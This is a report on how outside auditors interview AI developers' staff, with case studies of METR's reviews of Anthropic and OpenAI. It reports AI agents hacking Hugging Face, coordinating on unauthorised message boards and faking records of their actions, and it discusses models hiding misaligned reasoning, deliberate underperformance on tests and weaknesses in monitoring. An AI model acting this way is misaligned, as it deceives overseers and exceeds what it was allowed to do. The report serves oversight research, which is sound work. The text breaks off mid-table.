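# Independence and separation in external auditors' interviews with AI developers' staff

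## External audits of AI developers and the place of staff interviews

In an external audit of an AI developer, an outside body with access to non-public information examines the company's safety claims, systems or practices. Financial auditors, aircraft certifiers and food inspectors do comparable work under long-settled rules, but AI auditing is new, and companies and auditors still negotiate most of its terms case by case. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and that few of them looked at how the companies make decisions about risk.

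External auditors gained somewhat more access in the autumn of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, though the blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise.

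Auditors read documents, test models and interview staff. Staff can explain things that no document records, but working for the developer and with one another can influence what they say. Two safeguards affect how far an auditor can trust their answers: the auditor's independence from the developer, and the separation of interviewees from one another and from their employer's account.

### How an audit proceeds

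The contract for an audit sets out its scope, meaning the risks, systems and practices the auditor will examine, and who is responsible for what. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets a company formally meet its commitments while critical risks go unexamined, and they want auditors to be free to widen the inquiry as problems emerge. That freedom is hard to get. In the first phase of OpenAI's agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the assessment covers a single large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader scope.

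Auditors next need access to models, logs, internal documents and staff. Interviewing staff requires, among other things, a list of names. In the lightest kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, the developer supplies both the organisation chart and the list of key staff. An auditor who works only from that list will not interview anyone the developer left off it.

The auditor then gathers evidence and checks it. Before the findings are final, the developer gets a chance to correct factual errors, add context and respond to preliminary conclusions. Brundage and colleagues support this step as a matter of fairness, if it happens at fixed points and the auditor records the developer's responses. The step has a drawback for interviews, because the draft may give the employer its first look at what staff told the auditor. In a team of five, the employer may be able to work out who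 made an anonymous remark.

Brundage and colleagues propose that the board and relevant executives receive the full audit report, that regulators also receive it in some cases, and that the public receive a summary the auditor has confirmed to be fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI provides an attestation (a formal statement that the fact is true) or if Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

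This rule protects readers from hearsay, but it also keeps the public from seeing testimony that contradicts the employer and that nothing else can confirm, however carefully the auditor collected it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the arrangement. This seems right, because without that right a reader could not tell whether staff had answered a question reassuringly or the auditor had to stay silent about it.

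### Internal audit and public testing

Many large companies have an internal audit department, and an AI developer could set one up too. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) define internal audit as a function that gives independent assurance about governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board. It is designed to have unrestricted access to internal information, which is more access than most outsiders get. It may also interview staff, which Gomez and colleagues class as "operational information", together with incident records and internal test results.

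A company can hire an outside firm to run its internal audit, so the auditor's employer does not determine whether an audit is internal or external. An internal audit serves the company's own governance, whereas people outside the company are supposed to be able to rely on an external audit. Brundage and colleagues hold that internal audit alone is not independent enough to provide credible assurance. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) adds that internal auditors may go easy on colleagues because they do not want to be seen as slowing them down. Apollo sells external audits and so has an interest in this argument, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would affect an interview at least as much as a review of documents.

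Testing a model through its public interface involves sending it inputs and studying its outputs, with no more help from the developer than any customer gets. This can show that a model gives dangerous instructions, but not who knew about the problem before release or whether anyone objected. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes a related limit of tests on finished models, even those with privileged access. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the procedures and norms around the model, such as how the company responds when its monitors flag something.

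The same gap appears when outsiders ask whether a developer keeps its own promises. Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company adheres to its framework, and proposes that a third party check. The reviewer has to find out what people did, and model outputs are little help with that.

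### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in how much their readers must take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. Their paper has 48 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo and other bodies that do this kind of work, so the scheme partly reflects auditors' own views of what their profession should become. No regulator has adopted the scheme as a binding standard in the form proposed, and it is best read as a vocabulary for describing audits.

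| Level | Duration | Main access | Staff interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; a limited set of internal documents and written company statements | Key staff, about governance structure and reporting lines |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; safety documentation, decision records, samples of training logs | Staff across safety, security, policy and product, about how decisions happen in practice |
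| AAL-3, high | Several years for the lead auditor | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision; internal safety communications | All relevant personnel |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full organisational access for several independently selected teams; tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Staff at short notice |

Auditors therefore use interviews even at the lowest level, but only to help them understand who reports to whom. Interviews start to provide substantive evidence at AAL-2, where the auditor compares what staff describe with what the policies require.

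The levels also differ in the kinds of falsehood an auditor can catch. Brundage and colleagues distinguish error (an honest mistake or misstatement) from fraud (intentional deception). At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch sloppy practice or cherry-picked test results, but still assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-3 audit should detect most concealment, but could still miss very sophisticated deception, for instance by a company that had compromised the monitoring equipment.

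AAL-4 drops the presumption of good faith and is designed for a well-resourced company that will exploit any opportunity to cheat. The benchmark is the verification of arms control treaties. Auditors would check the computing hardware, keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and make unannounced visits. Several teams with no shared dependencies would verify the same claims, and employees who disclosed hidden computing power could receive a bounty. Short-notice interviews are part of this approach because they leave less time for anyone to prepare the staff. Brundage and colleagues do not claim that AAL-4 would catch a completely novel method of evasion.

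Most of these kinds of audit do not exist yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They thought AAL-2 was possible by early to mid 2026 with some investment, AAL-3 was at least very difficult, and AAL-4 was infeasible at that time. Their cost estimates, which they label very uncertain, are $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, around $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders.

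This matters for interviews because auditors at both levels now within reach assume that the company is honest. An AAL-2 auditor who hears the same account from eight employees has no built-in protection against the possibility that someone wrote it for them. Hardware verification would take years of work, but interviewing the employees separately mainly requires scheduling, and is probably one of the few precautions against a prepared account that an ordinary audit could take now.

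### What interviews can and cannot establish

Interviews are most clearly useful for recovering decisions that nobody wrote down. A release checklist may have "safety review complete" ticked, but an engineer can add that the review was still running when a colleague ticked the box, or that the team had agreed verbally to treat a partial review as enough. Brundage and colleagues recommend interviews for topics like these, where there is little documentation.

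Interviews can also bring out dissent. Minutes tend to record a group's decision, and they don't show objections that someone dropped before the meeting. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to suppress their own doubts and explain away warnings, as a reason to bring in outsiders. They also say that a culture of cutting corners may come up in interviews and point to failures elsewhere.

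Interviews can also reveal gaps between policy and practice. A policy may require staff to escalate an alarming test result within a day, while the people who run the tests have never heard of it, or know about it but think complying would harm their careers. Interviewing the people who wrote a safety assessment can show an auditor why they wrote it and under what pressure, which helps the auditor judge how far to believe it. Investigations of particular incidents use interviews for all these purposes, and METR's proposed approach to them includes interviewing employees and studying the model's transcripts and training conditions.

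An interview alone, though, establishes only that a person gave a certain answer. It cannot show what a model can do, because the staff may not know. It also cannot show that the model an auditor tested is the one customers use; at AAL-2, the auditor compares the two technically. And it is weak evidence that something did not happen. An employee may sincerely say that the company has no undisclosed training runs when only another team would know of one. To rule out such runs, an auditor needs records of how the company used its computing hardware.

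A single account of dissent may be true but unrepresentative. If one researcher says that management ignored her warning, the auditor has a reason to look for emails about the warning and ask who else heard it. Interviews are generally more useful for deciding where to look than for settling a question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building whole assessments around specific safety claims that the auditor tries to verify or falsify. Testimony fits fairly naturally into this approach as one line of evidence for each claim.

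### Independence and separation

An auditor is independent if the person who asks the questions and writes the report has no financial, personal or contractual ties that could bias the findings. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards such as cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and disclosure of financial relationships.

Separation means keeping interviewees from hearing one another's answers, or the employer's official answers, before they give their own. The basic tool is a private interview, with no manager, company lawyer or colleague present.

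An auditor can have independence or separation without the other. For example, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an auditor whose staff work inside the company with something like an employee's access. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Even if Accenture interviewed every employee alone and took scrupulous notes, a sceptic could still wonder what it would leave out of a report on a business partner, though nothing here shows that it would leave anything out.

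The reverse failure is also possible. An auditor funded by a charity, with no tie to the developer, might interview six engineers together with their manager in the room. Although the auditor is independent, it would learn mostly what the manager is willing to let it hear.

A private room does not fully solve this either, because employees know they will still work for the company the next day. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who, according to a spokesperson, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones (Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026, a repost of a CNBC report). OpenAI disputed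 his characterisation. His account cannot establish how common the fear is, because it is second-hand and comes from one side of a dispute. But if even some staff feel it, an auditor could formally meet both safeguards and still get guarded answers.

### Alone or together, one after another or at once

An auditor first decides whether to interview people alone or together and, if alone, whether to hold the interviews one after another or at the same time. "Separate" and "sequential" therefore describe different choices, although discussions of interview method sometimes treat them as rival options. Brundage and colleagues sort interviews by whom the auditor meets (executives and board members, the owners of particular processes, other staff, or anyone in casual conversation). Any of these people could be interviewed under any of the designs below.

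| Design | Who is present | Timing | What the auditor gains | When answers can influence one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential interviews | One employee | One after another | Earlier answers can shape later questions | Before the first interview and between interviews |
| Simultaneous interviews | One employee each | All at once | No interviewee can learn the questions from another | Before the interviews |
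| Joint interview | Two or more employees | One meeting | Colleagues can correct and prompt one another | Before and during the meeting |
| Separate, then joint | One employee, then several | Two rounds | A record of individual answers before the group talks | Before and during the first round, unless it is simultaneous, and throughout the second |

Sequential interviews suit an auditor who does not yet know what to ask. If the third interviewee mentions an abandoned safety test, the auditor can ask the fourth about it. The drawback is that earlier interviewees can tell later ones what the auditor asked. By the tenth interview, nine people could do this, and some of them may work closely with the tenth interviewee.

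Simultaneous interviews close that channel but require at least one interviewer per interviewee. Apollo's team at OpenAI has six members, so it could interview at most six employees at once if each member could work alone, or three if they worked in pairs. The interviewers also cannot use one another's findings until the round is over. An auditor could partly address these problems by asking a few fixed questions simultaneously and then following up in sequence.

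Neither timetable controls for what employees heard before the interviews. If a manager sent everyone a summary of the incident on Monday, employees may all repeat it on Thursday, even if they are interviewed simultaneously. Interviewing employees separately also doesn't keep their answers private from their employer if a company lawyer is in the room.

### Why answers match

Agreement among interviewees is sometimes corroboration, but not always. Suppose five engineers all tell an auditor that the company completed its safety tests before releasing a model. Their agreement could have come about in at least three ways.

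The five may agree because they all know what happened, having taken part in the tests or seen the results. Auditors want this kind of agreement, and interviewing the five separately does not remove it. Their answers should match on the main facts and differ in detail, since the engineer who ran the tests and the one who read the summary saw different things.

Innocent discussion can produce the same five answers. Perhaps only one engineer saw the tests finish and told the others over lunch. All five are sincere, and some may no longer remember which parts they saw themselves. Their five statements rest on one observation, so if the first engineer was mistaken about the date, the others will probably repeat the mistake. Separate interviews prevent further mixing of accounts but cannot undo a conversation that took place last month, so the auditor has to ask each person how they know.

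The third source is coaching, in which the employer tells staff what to say or leave out. The five answers then add little to the company's own statement, whether or not that statement is true. Identical wording or a shared omission might be a sign of coaching, but engineers who have all read the same honest incident report will repeat its phrases too. Coaching is also hard to distinguish from ordinary management. A lawyer's memo reminding staff to protect trade secrets is normal, but it becomes coaching if it suggests how to describe a failed test, even if the lawyer believes the description is fair. Employees can also agree on a false story among themselves, for example to protect a colleague, and an auditor would see much the same signs.

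## Case reports from METR's reviews, 2025 to 2026

In its published reviews, METR explains, in varying detail, how it questioned AI developers and what the developers could remove from its text. The October 2025 review includes the clearest attempt to keep interviewees away from their employer's official answers. METR got far more data in its later work but wrote less about how it handled interviews.

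### The sabotage review of October 2025

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and described the exercise as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety framework.

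METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in an appendix how the work proceeded. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the report and its planned redactions for the public version, and discussed the draft with them in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also shared a parallel review by an internal team and let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

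METR then asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on in its analysis. It had used a similar one with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. For each of the ten main assumptions, Anthropic was to state whether it could confirm it and briefly explain why, but METR could not publish the answers. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce its dangerous capabilities. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform on tests at any point in training. Several concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and whether Anthropic had trained the model to make that reasoning look harmless. A catch-all assumption was that Anthropic had not withheld any other information a researcher would consider essential.

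A checklist mainly protects against omission. An auditor can't ask about a training method it has never heard of, and the catch-all makes it the company's job to mention one. Written answers also commit the company to a position, so a later contradiction is easy to see. The checklist protects much less against false answers, because the company filling it in also holds most of the evidence.

METR tried to catch false answers in two ways that conflict. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the completed checklist, so that an engineer who spotted a mistake could object. After reading the answers, it also asked to interview employees who had not seen them, to check for misrepresentation. Someone who has read the official answer may repeat it or assume that a better-informed colleague wrote it, so each employee who reads the checklist leaves one fewer who must answer from memory. An auditor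 could get most of both benefits by interviewing employees first and circulating the answers afterwards. METR doesn't report whether Anthropic circulated the answers, or how it would have established that an interviewee had not seen them.

To find interviewees, Anthropic posted an open call on its Slack for volunteers who knew the subject. It also allowed METR to contact these volunteers and other employees privately and to interview them one to one. Each of these arrangements deals with a different problem:

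- With an open call, no manager draws up the list of witnesses. The volunteers select themselves, though, and employees with something awkward to report may be the least willing to answer a call from their employer.
- The right to approach other employees goes some way to correcting this. METR could look for the engineer who had actually run a piece of training, whether or not she had volunteered.
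- Private contact makes it harder for the employer to learn whom METR approached and to brief that person beforehand.
- A one-to-one interview keeps managers and colleagues out of the conversation.

None of this would have stopped Anthropic from briefing the whole company before it posted the call, but there is no sign that it did.

By the time the review came out on 28 October, METR had interviewed one employee. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between the checklist and what this employee believed to be true. This is some evidence for the company's answers, because the employee had not read them, but it is very weak. The ten assumptions covered training methods, test results, computation inside the model and the details of METR's access, and probably few people at Anthropic had first-hand knowledge of all of these. An employee who had never heard of a problem would also have agreed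 with the checklist.

Because METR interviewed only one employee, it also could not check whether several employees would independently give the same account, although it could separate that employee from the employer's account. A contradiction would have been more informative than agreement, because one well-placed engineer who remembered things differently would have been enough to reopen the question.

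### The answer that Anthropic corrected

One of the checklist answers turned out to be doubtful, though METR does not attribute this discovery to the interview. Anthropic had first indicated that it put only negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. After reading the answers, METR asked the company for more detail on five points, including this one. Anthropic then found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. It later described how it had addressed such pressure when it published documentation for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

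The correction affected the substance of the review. Developers read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without writing about it. In its final text, METR still disagreed significantly with Anthropic's report on three points. On one, METR argued that Opus 4 might have learned to leave misaligned goals out of its reasoning, and considered this especially plausible if training had pushed the model that way. It nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low.

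METR attributed the episode to miscommunication inside Anthropic, which seems the likelier explanation. A company intent on deceiving METR could have repeated the word "negligible", and METR would probably have struggled to refute it. Anthropic instead investigated and reported evidence against its own answer. Whoever wrote the first answer may still have been careless or less than candid, but an honest person could also have got it wrong, because many people work on training a large model and the one who fills in a form about it may not know about every signal the others used.

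Interviews with separated employees could catch this kind of error as readily as a lie, as long as the auditor reaches somebody on the right team. An engineer who knew about the training pressure and had not read the official answer would have described that pressure. If she had read the answer first, she might have decided the effect was too small to mention. The auditor should be slow to treat a mismatch as evidence of dishonesty, because doing so too quickly would teach companies not to look into awkward questions. Once the separate answers are on record, a joint interview can help clear up the misunderstanding.

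Outsiders can't tell whether METR missed this error in its one interview or had no opportunity to catch it. METR doesn't say when the interview took place, which may have been after the correction, or whether it asked the employee about training pressure.

The other four requests had mixed results. Anthropic supplied evidence about its checks on the accuracy of its monitors, and about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model. It also explained how it had estimated the growth in computing power between models, but METR could not directly verify the estimate. Asked about whistleblowing in the last request, Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage. The lack of reports, which METR learned of from the employer rather than from employees, could mean that nobody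 had a concern or that nobody with a concern used the official channel. Private interviews are one of the few ways to find out which.

### Four companies in one assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and supervised them. METR first wrote a private report for each company. It wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

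METR therefore had much broader access to models than in 2025, but its summary of the process mentions no staff interviews. Most of what it learned about practices inside the companies came from the companies themselves. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists some of this evidence, including statements that the companies had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic had needed to correct a similar assurance a few months earlier. Because the statements cover only intentional training, they leave out accidental pressure, which the people who sign them may not know about. METR also had information about how the models were built, and it tested how well they performed without written reasoning. A few separate interviews with training engineers would still have been a natural way to check the statements.

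Companies could also leave the exercise silently at any time until they approved the release of their non-public information. This probably made it easier to recruit four competitors for an unprecedented pilot, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked its private report. The option to leave silently also gives a company some leverage even if it stays, because the auditor would lose months of work if it left.

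### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigator from Redwood was under contract to METR. OpenAI first planned for two days on its premises, then invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days.

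METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour. Six of the questions closely matched ideas for such investigations that METR had published shortly before. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem.

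The published accounts differ on the dates the outside investigation covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives the period as 26 June to 13 July but adds that nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later, so the difference is small in practice.

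METR asked to speak with researchers who were investigating the incident, and spoke with nine of them in some depth, roughly eight during the first visit. In its account of these conversations, METR does not say who picked the nine, whether it met them one at a time, or whether a manager or lawyer was present.

The nine interviewees were a sensible choice for giving METR their impression of the agents' behaviour and explaining how OpenAI had put together its datasets. They were poorly placed to give an independent second account of events, because they were helping to work out the company's answers, whereas in October 2025 METR had looked for people who had not seen the company's answers. The nine were studying the same incident for the same employer and presumably discussed it every day, so agreement among them could have rested on one person's observation.

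According to the report, several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. In a public presentation, OpenAI also described the use of such boards since May. The claim may well be true, but the researchers may all have heard it from the same source.

The interviews were more useful as a source of leads, although METR could not follow some of them because they were out of scope. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they joined in so readily. METR recorded the remark and noted that investigating it was out of scope.

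METR did thoroughly check one thing without relying on anyone's account: whether OpenAI had given it all the relevant data. On the second visit it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had posted on the main message board. Fifteen were about the attack, and METR could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six, which still meant that most of the activity was missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample, estimated the share it had provided at roughly 30 per cent, and invited METR back to review a fuller collection. With about 1,300 transcripts, METR could trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the rest to a likely author.

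The first set could have misled METR even if everyone at OpenAI was honest. The researchers who assembled it could have sincerely told METR, in nine separate interviews, that it covered the attack. METR learned a good deal from the larger set, including that some agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions. It still had to take OpenAI's word on a few other matters, such as the attestation that nobody had redacted the transcripts, although it noticed nothing to contradict this.

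The investigators also depended on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the 1,300 transcripts. Many were millions of words or word fragments long, and three people could not read them all. Copies of the same model made up around 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. Using a developer's product to read the evidence ties an auditor to that developer, although discussions of independence usually concentrate on money and personal ties.

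### Later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR reviewed three more rounds of Anthropic's risk reporting in 2026. Anthropic shared an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* followed in May and also drew on non-public materials. METR's summaries of these two reviews mention no interviews.

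The May review deals with another sort of testimony, staff answers collected by the employer. Anthropic had cited an internal survey about the use of Opus 4.6 when it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests of the model.

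The October 2026 review included no interviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review relatively lightweight and expected different terms for future work.

METR's much larger November review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR's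 access included interviews with the company's researchers. It is unclear from these accounts whether METR interviewed people separately, who chose them or who else attended, so the assessment cannot yet count as a case of separated interviews.

Some of the staff evidence was informal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in Slack polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If colleagues could see one another's votes in a poll, their answers were not separate. Separation would not have fixed the main weakness, which is that people who enjoy working with a new tool may all overrate it. METR had made much the same criticism of Anthropic's survey in May.

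METR also had a measure that did not depend on anyone's opinion of their own work. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This isn't directly comparable with the productivity figure, since an engineer can write code much faster without the company's models improving at the same rate. It would therefore be a mistake to quote the twelvefold figure as METR's finding about the pace of progress.

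Alongside the assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL also quotes METR's view that the company's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's willingness to publish this criticism is evidence that it had kept its independence.

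### Control over what the public reads

Companies had some control over METR's published text in all five of these cases, but the terms varied.

| METR publication | What the company could do | What happened, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Review the text under a nondisclosure agreement, on an informal understanding that this was only to prevent leaks | Anthropic made no changes |
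| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave silently; no right to approve the public report | Companies removed some supporting detail; METR flagged only redactions it considered highly relevant |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms | OpenAI made several redactions, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning |
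| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| R&D acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that this had happened | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The amount Anthropic removed from METR's reports did not match its formal power over them. It had a veto in October 2026 but redacted nothing, while in November it removed most of the evidence behind METR's main conclusions, though it had no veto over the reporting of the conclusions themselves. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but outsiders can't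 assess it without the details. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, particularly regretted the loss of METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge how long the acceleration might last. METR had at least secured the right to tell readers that material was missing.

Critics of the August investigation disputed that it was independent at all. They objected that the team was too small, the questions were too narrow, and OpenAI could redact the text and would decide whether to invite METR again. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice extended the visit and had supplied more data when METR asked.

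METR concedes a good part of the criticism. In August it wrote that it had been aware while working that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. On the Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledged that it had offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because it needed good working relationships. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions in both cases. A reader commented on METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

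METR takes no payment for these assessments, though it used about $400,000 worth of free OpenAI credits in August, so it depends on developers mostly for access. Its public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that this dependence has not dictated its main conclusions. An effect on smaller choices is harder to rule out, because readers never see the sentences METR dropped. Testimony is probably more exposed to this effect than other evidence, because a test can be rerun, while one employee's private remark is seldom "solidly defensible" by itself. An auditor that omits unflattering claims it cannot defend to that standard will tend to keep benchmark scores and leave out an engineer's dissent.

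## Case reports from auditors working inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-level access, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By then, the details of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents were public. Altman described the arrangement as "employee-like access" to internal company systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

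How much employee-level access helps with interviews depends largely on how broadly one reads the term. An employee can usually message a colleague without asking permission, read the channel where people argue about a test result, and hear over lunch that somebody is unhappy. An auditor that could do all this would find its own witnesses, often without the employer knowing whom it had spoken to. But the term could also mean access to computers and little else. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes an October proposal in which METR asked, ideally, for "codebase and infrastructure access" comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. An auditor with that access could read the training code but might still need permission to speak to the person who wrote it.

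### The pilot of July and August

METR and Redwood Research had already tried working inside OpenAI when Altman made his promise. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

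This is fairly good evidence that outsiders who can read the code can find real problems in three weeks. It is much weaker evidence about testimony, because the findings don't depend on how candid the staff were. A researcher can demonstrate a flaw in software regardless of who first pointed to it. Reuters' account also leaves unclear whether the escort sat in on the researchers' conversations with staff. If so, every conversation had a witness from the employer. If the escort only walked the researchers between rooms and watched the devices, they could still have held private interviews.

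OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, about ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers can't tell whether a passage has been shortened. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

Control of the text had been even tighter in an ordinary model test a few weeks earlier. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. A company with a right of approval can object to tone and conclusions as well as to leaked secrets. Readers at least knew about this requirement, because METR disclosed it at the start of the post.

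### The November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors on 16 November, with protocols on matters such as employee discussions, attestation and cooling-off periods. Their tasks differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research is examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still awaited agreement on its scope.
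- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is assessing the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs.

The table sets these agreements beside the summer pilot and METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic.

| Auditor and company | Duration | Staff the auditor may approach, and how | Publishing what staff say | Who can redact what |
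|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Three weeks | Some technical staff; escort on site | Only a broad summary of the work | OpenAI: sensitive information; auditors could not independently disclose redactions |
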